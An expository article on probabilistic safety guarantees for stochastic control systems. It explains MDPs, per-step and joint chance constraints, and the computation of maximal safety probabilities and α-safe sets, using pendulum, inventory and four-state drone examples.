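# Controllers that stay safe with high probability: chance constraints and average-reward Markov decision processes

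## Control under random noise and Markov decision processes

A controller repeatedly decides what a machine does next, such as how much torque a motor applies or which way a drone flies. Random disturbances also act on the machine, so the same decision in the same situation can have different results. Safe control under noise is the problem of choosing decisions that keep the machine within its operating limits for its whole run, with at least the probability the designer set in advance.

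Control theory describes a machine by an equation for how it moves. Since the 1950s, operations research has used Markov decision processes (MDPs), a general model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) connects the two fields by reducing the safety problem to a standard MDP problem, maximising the long-run average reward per step.

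### The system equation

Time runs in steps, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the system has a state $s_k$, which contains everything about the present that bears on the future. The controller picks an action $a_k$, a disturbance $d_k$ strikes, and the next state follows from the system equation:

$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, d_k)$$

The function f is fixed. For a machine it comes from the physics.

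Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, work with a 1 kg, 1 m pendulum that a motor has to hold upright, using time steps of 0.1 seconds. The state is the pendulum's angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. If the pendulum leans by 0.1 radians and is momentarily at rest, and the motor does nothing, gravity alone would give it an angular velocity of about 0.098 radians per second by the next step. The disturbance adds between −0.075 and 0.075, so the new velocity is between 0.023 and 0.173.

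Nobody knows in advance which value in that range will come up, but the designer knows how likely each value is. This is what "known noise distribution" means. For the pendulum, the disturbance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, cut off at −0.75 and 0.75 (the range above is a tenth of this, because a step lasts a tenth of a second). At each step, a new value is drawn from this distribution, independent of the earlier ones.

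The theory works under a slightly weaker assumption than independence. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) let the distribution of the disturbance depend on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier. The current state and action alone then determine the probabilities of the next state, which is the Markov property. Real wind seems to violate this property, since one gust tends to follow another. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) uses the standard fix of adding the latest disturbance to the state so that it includes the recent past, though this makes the set of states larger.

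The more demanding assumption is that the model is known, since friction and contact between bodies are hard to model accurately, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. The basic theory also assumes that the controller observes the full state. A safety probability computed from the model applies to the real machine only as far as both assumptions hold.

### From the equation to an MDP

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and for every state s and action a the probabilities p(s' | s, a) of each possible next state s'. It usually also has a reward for each step. Asking whether a system ever fails requires no reward, so the MDPs below omit it.

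The system equation and the noise distribution together determine these probabilities. To get p(s' | s, a), add up the probabilities of all the disturbances that take the system from s to s' under action a:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = P[f(s, a, d) = s']$$

The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues has an inventory example small enough to work out the MDP's transition table by hand. A shop stocks at most two units of an item. Each period it may order more, and then customers demand zero units with probability 0.1, one unit with probability 0.7, or two units with probability 0.2. The new stock is the old stock plus the order minus the demand, and never less than zero. If an empty shop orders one unit, it ends the period with one unit when demand is zero, which has probability 0.1, and with none when demand is one or two, which has probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. These two probabilities give one row of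 the table, and the same calculation gives the other rows.

Conversely, any table of transition probabilities can be written as a system equation with a disturbance that depends on neither state nor action. *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) takes this from a general result in probability theory. Which form to use is a matter of convenience. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a text on machine learning, describes a machine with ten states of repair that wears down at random with use and returns to the top state after a repair. The machine can be described by an equation, but the table is simpler.

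For the pendulum, the difficulty is the table, because angle and velocity vary continuously and a finite table has to approximate them on a grid.

### A drone with four states

The constraint set C is the set of states within the operating limits. For the pendulum, Omidi and colleagues define it as all states with an angle of at most 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) to either side and an angular velocity of at most 0.6 radians per second.

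An inspection drone is a simpler example. It is in one of four states: at its dock, at the site it inspects, at the edge of its safe flying area, or crashed. C contains every state except crash. At the dock the drone may stay or go to the site. At the site it may inspect, which leaves it there, or return, which usually brings it to the dock but sometimes to the edge. At the edge it can only try to recover. The entries below are the probabilities of the next state.

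| State | Action | dock | site | edge | crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock | stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dock | go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| site | inspect | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| site | return | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| edge | recover | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| crash | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same table can be written as a system equation in which the disturbance is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A drone that tries to return from the site reaches the dock if the number is below 0.9 and the edge otherwise. The other rows work the same way.

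Much of the literature on safe control does not use these probabilities. It treats the disturbance as adversarial, meaning that it always takes the worst possible value, and looks for a controller that stays safe even then. Omidi and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, object that such controllers become too cautious where dangerous events are rare. In the drone example, this approach treats the 0.001 probability of a crash during an inspection as if it were 1.

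### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing the control action. Policies differ in how much information they may use and whether they may choose actions at random.

The most general kind of policy is history-dependent, meaning the action may depend on every state and action so far. An example is "inspect until the drone has been to the edge twice, then return and stay at the dock". A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, as in "at the site, inspect before step 100 and return from then on". A stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these may be deterministic, choosing one action each time, or randomised, assigning probabilities to the available actions. A drone that tosses a coin on every visit to the site to decide between inspecting and returning follows a stationary randomised policy.

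The drone has exactly four stationary deterministic policies, since it has two choices at the dock, two at the site and none elsewhere. It has infinitely many policies of other kinds, but we can ignore them when the goal is safety over unlimited time. Li, Guo and Guo (2023), in *On reachability of Markov decision processes*, proved that with finitely many states and actions, some stationary deterministic policy attains the lowest probability of ever reaching a set of failure states among all policies, including history-dependent and randomised ones. The same policy is best from every starting state. The definition of safety in the 2025 paper by Omidi and colleagues can therefore mention only stationary deterministic policies without loss of generality.

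Intuitively, a drone at the site on step 5 has the same unlimited future as a drone at the site on step 5,000, so an action that is best for one is best for the other.

This argument fails when there is a deadline. Suppose the drone is at the site and only its next two steps count. If it returns at once, it reaches the edge and then crashes with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it inspects first and returns on the last step, the risk is 0.001, because a drone that has only just reached the edge is still in C when time runs out. The better action at the site is therefore to inspect with two steps left and to return with one step left, which no stationary policy can do. Schmid and Lygeros (2022) study safety over a fixed number of steps in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, and accordingly use Markov policies.

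The restriction to finitely many actions matters too. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) contains a counterexample with a single state to stay in, a bad state to avoid, and an infinite list of actions whose risks of leading to the bad state are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Because these risks have a finite sum, a policy that moves down the list at each step can make its total risk as small as one likes by starting far enough down. A stationary policy has the same positive risk at every step, so it eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1. This problem does not arise in a grid model, which has finitely many actions by construction.

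The result applies only to requirements on the states that the system visits. For requirements on the probability distribution over states, such as how spread out it may be, *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which every stationary deterministic policy fails but a randomised one succeeds. When the system must reach a goal as well as stay safe, stationary policies may fall short, whether deterministic or randomised. Omidi and colleagues proved this in their 2026 paper, with examples in which using only stationary policies lowers the probability of reaching the goal by an amount arbitrarily close to one.

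### Absorbing, recurrent and transient states

A state is absorbing if the process never leaves it after entering, whatever the controller does. Crash is the drone's only absorbing state. The dock is not absorbing because the drone can leave it, even though it can also stay there forever.

Many physical systems have no absorbing states. A pendulum that swings past 0.3 radians may well swing back, and its angle and velocity then no longer show that a violation occurred. A requirement on the whole trajectory depends on that information, so Omidi and colleagues change the model to make every state outside C lead only to itself, with probability 1. The altered process behaves exactly like the original until the first violation, then stays outside C permanently. Another option is to add a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether a violation has happened, but this increases the number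 of states.

The other two terms depend on the policy. A stationary policy fixes how actions are chosen in each state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no decisions. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the standard definitions. A state is recurrent if the chain, having started there, returns with probability 1, and hence infinitely often. It is transient if the expected number of visits is finite. The recurrent states form recurrent classes, which are groups of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves. A finite chain has at least one such class.

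If the drone always inspects when at the site, each visit leads to another with probability 0.999. The expected number of visits is therefore 1/0.001, or 1,000. Because this number is finite, the site is transient.

The drone has four stationary deterministic policies. Under the two that stay at the dock, the recurrent classes are {dock} and {crash}, and site and edge are transient. Under the two that always leave the dock, {crash} is the only recurrent class, and every state in C is transient.

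An MDP is multichain if some stationary policy has more than one recurrent class. The process can then settle permanently into different regions, some with higher average reward than others. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, connect this with moves that no later action can undo, such as a robot descending a slope too steep to climb back up. If every mistake can be reversed, the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. An irreversible failure such as a crash can make it differ between starting states, which considerably complicates the mathematics of average reward.

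### The question

From which states, and with which policy, does the system stay in C with probability at least α?

Here α is the confidence level, the number that the designer chooses. In symbols, the question is for which starting states s there is a policy π with

$$P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k] \ge \alpha$$

where the subscript gives the starting state and the superscript the policy. The probability on the left is the safety probability of π from s. The states for which such a policy exists form the α-safe set. Schmid and Lygeros ask the same question for a fixed number of steps. Here k runs without end, so a drone that survives a million steps and then crashes counts as unsafe.

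At its dock, the drone has a safety probability of 1 because it can stay there. Its safety probability at the site is less obvious. Each further inspection carries a one-in-a-thousand risk. Returning may end the danger in one step, or it may put the drone at the edge, where it has a one-in-five chance of crashing and otherwise ends up back at the site with the same choice.

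## What a chance constraint requires

A chance constraint requires that an event occur with at least a stated probability. The term comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, applied it to planning over time under uncertainty. They split the problem into finding the best probability distributions and then finding decision rules of a prescribed form that come as close to those distributions as possible.

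In control, the event is that the state respects the operating limits, and it matters a great deal whether this must hold at one moment or throughout the run. Abate, Prandini and colleagues considered the whole run in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008). They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, to compute policies with the highest probability of staying in a safe region for a fixed number of steps, and tried it on a temperature regulation problem.

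### Per-step and joint constraints

A per-step constraint limits the risk at each step separately. If p is the required probability, it reads

$$P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C] \ge p \quad \text{for each } k$$

A joint constraint over N steps concerns the run up to step N as a whole:

$$P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, N] \ge \alpha$$

If k runs without end instead of stopping at N, the result is the joint constraint over unlimited time, which defines the α-safe set.

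The per-step constraint has "for each k" outside the probability, so it limits the chance of failure at each step separately. Different runs may fail at different steps without any one step exceeding its limit. The joint constraints put "for all k" inside the probability, so a run that fails at even one step counts as a failure.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, write the joint probability as the expected value of a product. Each step contributes a factor of 1 if the state is in C and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the run has no violation.

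The probability of staying safe for unlimited time is the limit of the N-step probabilities, which never increase as N grows. If the drone starts at the site and always inspects, it survives N steps with probability $0.999^N$. This policy meets a joint constraint with α = 0.95 over 51 steps but violates it over 52. Over unlimited time, its probability of staying safe is zero.

Some papers use "per-step" for a weaker requirement. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) describes it as a condition on the next state only, given the current one. Always inspecting meets that condition with p = 0.999 for as long as the drone flies, although the drone is certain to crash eventually. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) uses the formula above, in which each step's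 probability is calculated from the start of the run. By that formula, the same policy breaks a per-step constraint with p = 0.99 from step 11 onwards.

A crashed drone stays crashed, so if it is in C at step N, it has been in C all along. For irreversible failures, then, the formula above at step N is the same as a joint constraint over N steps. The two constraints differ when a system can leave C and return, as the pendulum can. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. The violation is a nuisance, but the building can cool down again, so it may be reasonable to control the fraction of time spent outside the limits, which would not be reasonable for an aircraft.

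### One percent per step

Suppose a system runs for 100 steps and has a 1% probability of being outside C at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability of no violation is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

Violations at different steps need not be independent. The same 1% of runs might be outside C at every step, in which case 99% of runs have no violation. Or every run might be outside C at exactly one step, chosen at random, and then no run is safe throughout. Both of these systems and the independent one meet the same per-step constraint with p = 0.99, so the risk at each step does not determine the risk of the whole run.

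### Boole's inequality

It is enough for a bound, however. Boole's inequality holds that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Applied to a run of N steps that starts in C, it gives

$$P[s_k \notin C \text{ for some } k \le N] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} P[s_k \notin C]$$

A controller that must stay safe over 100 steps with 95% probability can have a total risk of at most 5%. Dividing that risk equally allows 0.05% per step, and if no step exceeds its share, the total cannot exceed 5%. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give the general rule that to guarantee a joint probability α over N steps, the per-step probability p must be at least (N − 1)/N + α/N.

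Evaluating a joint constraint directly requires integrating over the states at all the steps together, which becomes harder as the number of steps grows. To avoid this, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses Boole's inequality to replace the joint constraint with many separate ones.

This approach makes the controller cautious, particularly over long runs. Wang and Gros observe that p approaches 1 quickly as N grows, until the per-step constraint practically bans violations. How cautious the controller must be depends on the noise. If noise pushes the state off its planned course by a normally distributed amount, the plan has to keep some margin from the limit. The last column below gives that margin in standard deviations.

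| Steps | Probability of no violation with an independent 1% risk per step | Per-step share of a 5% risk | Margin needed for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.05% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.005% | 3.9 |

The margin grows slowly. If the steps are independent, Boole's inequality is only slightly conservative. For a 95% probability of staying safe over 100 steps, it gives an allowed violation probability of 0.05% per step, and the exact value is 0.0513%.

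The waste comes mainly from correlation in time, as Wang and Gros also note. A pendulum that is past its limit now will probably still be past it a tenth of a second later. Suppose 1% of runs leave C, and each of these stays outside for 20 steps. The per-step risks then add up to 0.2, so Boole's inequality guarantees only 80% safety, although 99% of runs are safe. To certify 95% safety this way, the designer would have to reduce the share of runs that leave C to 0.25%.

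The sum is the expected number of violations, so a run with 20 violations counts 20 times. One formulation in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) limits this number as a conservative substitute for limiting the probability of any collision.

Giving more of the risk to the steps at which the plan passes close to a limit helps somewhat. According to Wang and Gros, though, optimising the shares takes a lot of computation and the result is still too cautious. Over unlimited time, equal shares are useless because each would be zero. Shares that shrink fast enough, such as 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, can add up to 5%, but then the system has to become steadily safer as it runs.

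Cordiano and colleagues avoid the waste by counting only the first violation in each run:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P[s_k \notin C \text{ and } s_j \in C \text{ for all } j < k] \;=\; 1 - P[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k]$$

Each run has at most one first violation, so the sum counts each failed run once and the inequality becomes an equality. In the example with the 20-step excursions, the sum is 1%, which is correct. To identify first violations, Cordiano and colleagues record past violations in yes-or-no entries of the state, as described earlier.

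### Why predictive controllers often use per-step constraints

In model predictive control, a widely used method, the controller plans a sequence of actions at each step, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again. In the stochastic version, the plan must satisfy chance constraints, which often apply to each step separately even when the designer cares about the whole run.

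One reason for using per-step constraints is that these controllers often run with no end date. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) attributes the popularity of per-step constraints to the fact that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A joint constraint over unlimited time would then rule out every policy.

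Per-step constraints are also easier to compute with, since checking one requires only the distribution of the state at one time. Köhler and Zeilinger turn them into ordinary limits on a noise-free plan, tightened to leave a margin for the noise. Their method requires only a bound on the variance of the noise, and it takes about as long to compute as a predictive controller that ignores noise.

The constant replanning also makes the violation probability of the actual run hard to assess, as Cordiano and colleagues point out, because each joint constraint covers a plan that the controller will abandon one step later. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint whose window moves along with the system. Suppose a policy under such a constraint guarantees, from every state in C, a 95% probability of staying in C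 for the next 20 steps. Over 1,000 steps, which span 50 consecutive windows, it guarantees a safety probability of only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

Bad luck can also leave the controller without any acceptable plan. For example, a drone that must stay safe with 95% probability may drift to the edge of the safe region, where any next move fails with probability 0.2. No plan from there reaches 95%. The original requirement may still hold, because it averages over lucky and unlucky runs, but a controller that requires 95% each time it replans will find no plan it can use.

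For missions of known length, Wang and Gros require each new plan to be at least as safe, from the current state, as the plan it replaces, or to have a safety probability within a chosen factor of the old plan's. The old plan always meets this requirement, so the controller always has a plan to follow. Multiplying the initial safety probability by all the factors gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole mission is safe.

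The per-step constraint is convenient but cannot replace the joint one, and some recent work on predictive control constrains the whole trajectory instead. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, object that constraints on single time points give no guarantee for the whole run. They bound how far noise pushes the state from a noise-free companion trajectory, so that with the required probability the bound holds at every step up to a fixed horizon. They then shrink C by that distance and keep the companion trajectory inside the smaller set. If the system's own dynamics pull neighbouring states together, the distance grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the horizon.

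### Requirements that resemble the joint constraint

**Worst-case constraints.** The adversarial approach described earlier imposes a worst-case, or robust, constraint, which requires safety against every disturbance in a given set. If that set contains everything that can happen, a policy that meets the constraint is safe with probability 1. A policy that meets a joint chance constraint with α below 1 may still violate the worst-case constraint. For example, the drone completes ten inspections safely with probability $0.999^{10}$, or about 0.99, which meets a joint constraint with α = 0.95. But a crash is possible, so the inspections violate the worst-case constraint.

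A worst-case guarantee also depends on the assumed set of disturbances. The pendulum's disturbance goes up to 0.75 in either direction. If a designer assumes a maximum of 0.5, they may find a controller that is safe against every disturbance in that range but still lets the pendulum leave C often, because about 30% of the real disturbances are larger. Köhler and Zeilinger note that worst-case bounds may not exist for noise with no upper limit, such as noise that follows a full bell curve.

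**Limits on expected cumulative cost.** The standard constrained MDP attaches a cost c to each state and action and limits the expected total, usually with a discount factor γ:

$$E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k)\Big] \le d$$

Let the cost be 1 for every step outside C, let the limit d be 5, and ignore discounting for now. If every run spends one step outside C, the expected cost is 1, within the limit, but the safety probability is zero. If one run in 100 spends 1,000 steps outside C and the rest never leave, the expected cost is 10, over the limit, but the safety probability is 99%.

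With d = 0.05, the undiscounted limit implies 95% safety by Boole's inequality. Shen and colleagues use this kind of cautious replacement because many existing learning algorithms can handle expected costs but few can handle joint constraints.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) limits the discounted sum of the violation probabilities over unlimited time, which makes it possible to guarantee the constraint without any bound on the noise. But because later violations count for less, this limit does not bound the probability of ever failing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of only about 0.0066, so a system that is certain to fail at step 500 and at no other time would meet a limit of 0.05.

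**Chance constraints on a cost sum.** An average can hide rare disasters. If one run in 100 costs 400 and the others cost nothing, the average is 4, within a limit of 5. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore limit the probability of an expensive run:

$$P\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k) \le d\Big] \ge \alpha$$

With α = 0.995, this rejects the policy in the example. It still differs from a joint constraint, because it allows each run a total cost of up to d. If every run leaves C for three steps, at a cost of 1 per step, they all stay below d = 5 even though none is safe. With d = 0 and the same cost, the two requirements are identical, since only a run that never leaves C has zero cost. If the cost instead measures something unrelated to C, such as energy, a drone that never crashes can still break the constraint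 by using too much of its battery. A limit on total cost suits systems in which damage accumulates; Lu and Yi test their method on energy storage in a model power network.

**Chance constraints on the model.** In Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser's *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the costs are random, and in one version of the problem the transition probabilities are too. The chance constraint requires the expected discounted costs to stay within their limits with a given probability over these random quantities. Here "joint" refers to several cost limits holding together, not to the steps of a trajectory.

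Suppose a designer is unsure how risky a mission is and requires 95% confidence that its crash risk is at most 5%. A mission whose risk is 4% with probability 0.96 and 100% otherwise meets this requirement, although its overall probability of no crash is only 0.96 × 0.96, about 92%. A mission whose risk is zero with probability 0.9 and 20% otherwise fails the requirement, although its overall probability of no crash is 98%, which satisfies a joint constraint with α = 0.95.

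### Safety, reachability and reach-avoid

The joint constraint belongs to a small family of specifications on trajectories. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) defines these specifications using the time when a process first enters a set.

Reachability is the event that the process enters a given set at some time, either within N steps or ever. Safety, which they also call invariance, is the event that it never enters the complement of C. One event happens exactly when the other does not, so

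$$P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k] \;=\; 1 - P_s^{\pi}[s_k \notin C \text{ for some } k]$$

Because this holds for every policy, the highest safety probability from a state is one minus the lowest probability of reaching the unsafe set, and the same policies achieve both.

A reach-avoid specification requires the system to enter a target set and to stay in C until it does. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020) distinguishes a first-hitting version, in which the system may arrive at any time up to step N, from a terminal-hitting version, in which it must be in the target at step N.

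A controller can satisfy a safety specification and fail a reach-avoid one, or the reverse. Suppose the drone starts at its dock and its target is the site. If it stays at the dock, it is safe forever but never reaches the target. If it flies to the site, it arrives in one step with certainty and so satisfies the reach-avoid specification, even if it then inspects until it crashes.

Safety over a fixed number of steps can be written as a reach-avoid problem. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) makes C the target and requires the system to avoid everything outside C until the final time and to be in C at that time. Over unlimited time there is no final time at which to check, so Omidi and colleagues note that their safety objective cannot immediately be recast as a reach-avoid problem. They compute the probability of staying in C directly.

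## The highest achievable safety probability

Let V(s) be the highest safety probability that any policy achieves from state s. Some policy meets a joint constraint with α = 0.95 from the site exactly when V(site) is at least 0.95. V is easier to understand after seeing the same quantity for a run of fixed length.

### Working backwards from a deadline

Let $V_n(s)$ be the highest probability of staying in C for the next n steps, starting from s. With no steps left only the present matters, so $V_0$ is 1 for states in C and 0 for all others. Abate, Prandini and colleagues proved that the remaining values follow from a recursion. For every state s in C,

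$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_n(s')$$

and outside C the value is always 0. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

Schmid and Lygeros give a short derivation. A run stays in C for n + 1 steps if it is in C now and stays there for n steps from the next state. By the Markov property, the chance of staying in C for those n steps depends only on the next state. The chance for the whole run is therefore the average of $V_n$ over the possible next states, and the best action maximizes this average. Recording the best action for each state and each number of remaining steps yields a Markov policy. With finitely many actions, a best policy always exists. Abate and colleagues give a condition under which one also exists for a continuous range of actions.

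For the drone with one step left, $V_1$ is 1 at the site, where returning is the safest action, and 0.8 at the edge. With two steps left at the site, the recursion gives the same risks as before: inspecting first is safe with probability 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, and returning first with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Longer horizons follow in the same way:

| Steps left | Safety if the drone inspects first | Safety if it returns first | Safest first action |
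|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 1.0000 | return |
| 2 | 0.9990 | 0.9800 | inspect |
| 10 | 0.9910 | 0.9794 | inspect |
| 22 | 0.9792 | 0.9785 | inspect |
| 23 | 0.9782 | 0.9784 | return |
| 100 | 0.9773 | 0.9783 | return |

For horizons of 2 to 22 steps, the safest plan is to inspect until one step remains and then return. Each extra step lowers this plan's safety probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Returning at once lowers the safety probability by a little over 2 percentage points however long the run is, because a docked drone can stay docked. From 23 steps on, the accumulated inspection risk exceeds the risk of returning at once, so the safest first action is to return.

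In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) applied the recursion to a room that has to stay between 23 and 28 °C for 50 one-minute steps. The outside air is at 15 °C, the heating and cooling power is limited, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. They replaced the continuous temperatures with a grid and found a safety probability above 0.98 from every starting temperature in the range. In 1,000 simulated runs from 23 °C, the coldest permitted start, the temperature fell below 23 °C in 1.5% of them.

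### Removing the deadline

Like the safety probability of a single policy, $V_n(s)$ never increases with n, and in a finite model its limit is V(s). The limit satisfies the recursion with the step numbers removed:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for } s \in C$$

with V(s) = 0 outside C.

For the drone this takes a few lines. V(dock) is 1, because the drone can stay there. At the edge there is only one action, so V(edge) = 0.8 V(site). At the site, inspecting cannot be the best action over unlimited time, since it would require V(site) = 0.999 V(site), which only zero satisfies. Returning gives

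$$V(\text{site}) = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8\, V(\text{site})$$

and so V(site) = 0.9/0.92 = 45/46, or about 0.978. V(edge) is then 18/23, or about 0.783.

This calculation used the fact that V(dock) = 1, which does not follow from the equation. At the dock the equation reads V(dock) = max{V(dock), V(site)}, which holds whenever V(dock) is at least V(site). If V(dock) = c, the other equations give V(site) = 45c/46 and V(edge) = 18c/23, so every c between 0 and 1 gives a solution. The drone's safety probability would be zero everywhere with c = 0 and half its true value with c = 0.5.

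The equation has many solutions because it only relates each state's value to the values of its successors. With a deadline, the values at the last step are known, and they determine the values at all earlier steps. Over unlimited time there is no last step, so nothing fixes the overall scale.

The right solution is the largest one that never exceeds 1, as Tkachev and Abate note for processes without control. With control, take any solution f with values between 0 and 1, and follow the policy that picks a maximising action in every state. Then f(s) equals the average value of f after n steps from s, where runs that have left C count as zero. Since f is at most 1, this average is at most the probability that the run is still in C after n steps. This holds for every n, so f(s) is at most the safety probability of this policy, and therefore at most the highest achievable safety probability.

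V is a solution, so the policy that picks V's maximising actions has a safety probability of at least V(s). No policy can have a higher one, because none can exceed $V_n(s)$ for any n. The policy is stationary, since V does not depend on the step number.

To compute V by repeating the recursion, one must start from 1 on C. Starting from 0.5 gives half the true values, and starting from 0 gives 0 everywhere. The usual linear program for such an equation has a similar problem. It looks for the smallest function that satisfies a set of inequalities, and Gao and colleagues point out that here this function is zero. They look for the largest function instead, and add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action to select which action to use. This gives the exact answer, but programs with yes-or-no variables can take very long to solve when the model is large, and the average-reward method does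 not need them.

### The α-safe set

The α-safe set is the set of states s with V(s) ≥ α. Raising α can only remove states from it. For the drone, the set is {dock, site, edge} when 0 < α ≤ 18/23, {dock, site} when 18/23 < α ≤ 45/46, and {dock} when α is higher.

The 0.95-safe set is thus {dock, site}, but a drone starting at the site cannot remain in this set with probability 0.95. If it keeps inspecting forever, it eventually crashes. If it returns, it has a 0.1 probability of landing at the edge, which is outside the set. Its best chance of remaining in the set forever is therefore 0.9. The rest of the 0.978 comes from runs that pass through the edge and recover.

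Gao and colleagues define a set with the stronger property. A set is a probabilistic controlled invariant set at level α if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system *in that same set* with probability at least α. Every such set inside C is contained in the α-safe set, because a run that stays in the smaller set also stays in C. The converse is false, as the site shows.

To find the largest such set in a finite model, the algorithm starts with C and removes every state from which the system cannot stay in C with probability at least α. It then applies the same test to the remaining set, and repeats until there are no more states to remove. At level 0.95, the drone's set shrinks from C to {dock, site} and then to {dock}. At level 0.9, it stops at {dock, site}.

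They also ran this procedure on a robot in a four-by-four grid of cells with obstacles. When the robot tries to move forward, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts to one side. At level 0.9, the procedure stopped after two rounds.

The right set depends on its use. Predictive controllers often require each plan to end in a region from which the system can continue safely, and Gao and colleagues propose their sets for that purpose. When the question is whether the system stays in C, also requiring it to stay in a smaller set would wrongly reject the site at α = 0.95.

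The joint constraint averages over all runs, so it can be met even when some runs reach the edge, where the safety probability is only 0.783. From the site, 90% of runs reach the dock at once and stay safe for good, and the other 10% reach the edge, so the average safety probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.783 = 0.978. Requiring the remaining safety probability to be at least 0.95 at every moment is stricter, and no policy can guarantee it from the site.

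We can, however, bound how often a run gets into such trouble. Call 1 − V(s) the risk of state s. Under the best policy, the average risk after the next step equals the current risk. Doob's inequality, which Tkachev and Abate use for similar bounds, then shows that the risk ever reaches a level δ with probability at most the starting risk divided by δ. The risk is 1/46 at the site and 5/23 at the edge, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the probability that the drone ever reaches the edge. A run that starts with a safety probability of 0.95 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a state where that probability is 0.5 or less.

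### Complete safety and the worst case

For α = 1, the α-safe set is the fully safe set. In a finite model, an algorithm can find this set without any arithmetic on probabilities. It starts with C and repeatedly keeps only the states that have an action whose possible next states all lie in the current set, until the set stops changing.

In the drone example, the first round removes the edge because its only action may lead to a crash. The site stays because returning leads only to the dock or the edge, both of which are in C. The second round removes the site because the edge is no longer in the set. Only the dock remains, so the fully safe set is {dock}.

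The procedure would give the same answer whether the risk of a crash during an inspection were 0.5 or one in a billion, because it depends only on which transitions have positive probability. The fully safe set is therefore the same as the worst-case safe set, which is the set of states from which a controller can stay in C against an adversary who may choose any disturbance of positive probability.

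To prove this, suppose V(s) = 1. Under the best action, V(s) is an average of V over the possible next states. Since V is never more than 1, it must equal 1 at all of them. The same holds at each of those states, so no sequence of possible disturbances can drive the system out of C. Conversely, a policy that keeps the system in C under every possible disturbance is safe with probability 1.

At α = 1, knowing the probabilities gives the designer no advantage over a worst-case analysis of the same disturbances. The probabilities help when α is lower, because V distinguishes a state with a 2% risk from one with a 22% risk, while a worst-case analysis rejects both the site and the edge.

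With continuous disturbances the argument needs more care, because each individual value has probability zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers a system whose policy is already fixed. It assumes that the system equation is continuous, the safe region is bounded and includes its boundary, and the disturbance comes from a known bounded range in which every neighbourhood has positive probability. It then proves that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the safe region contains a nonempty set that the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbance.

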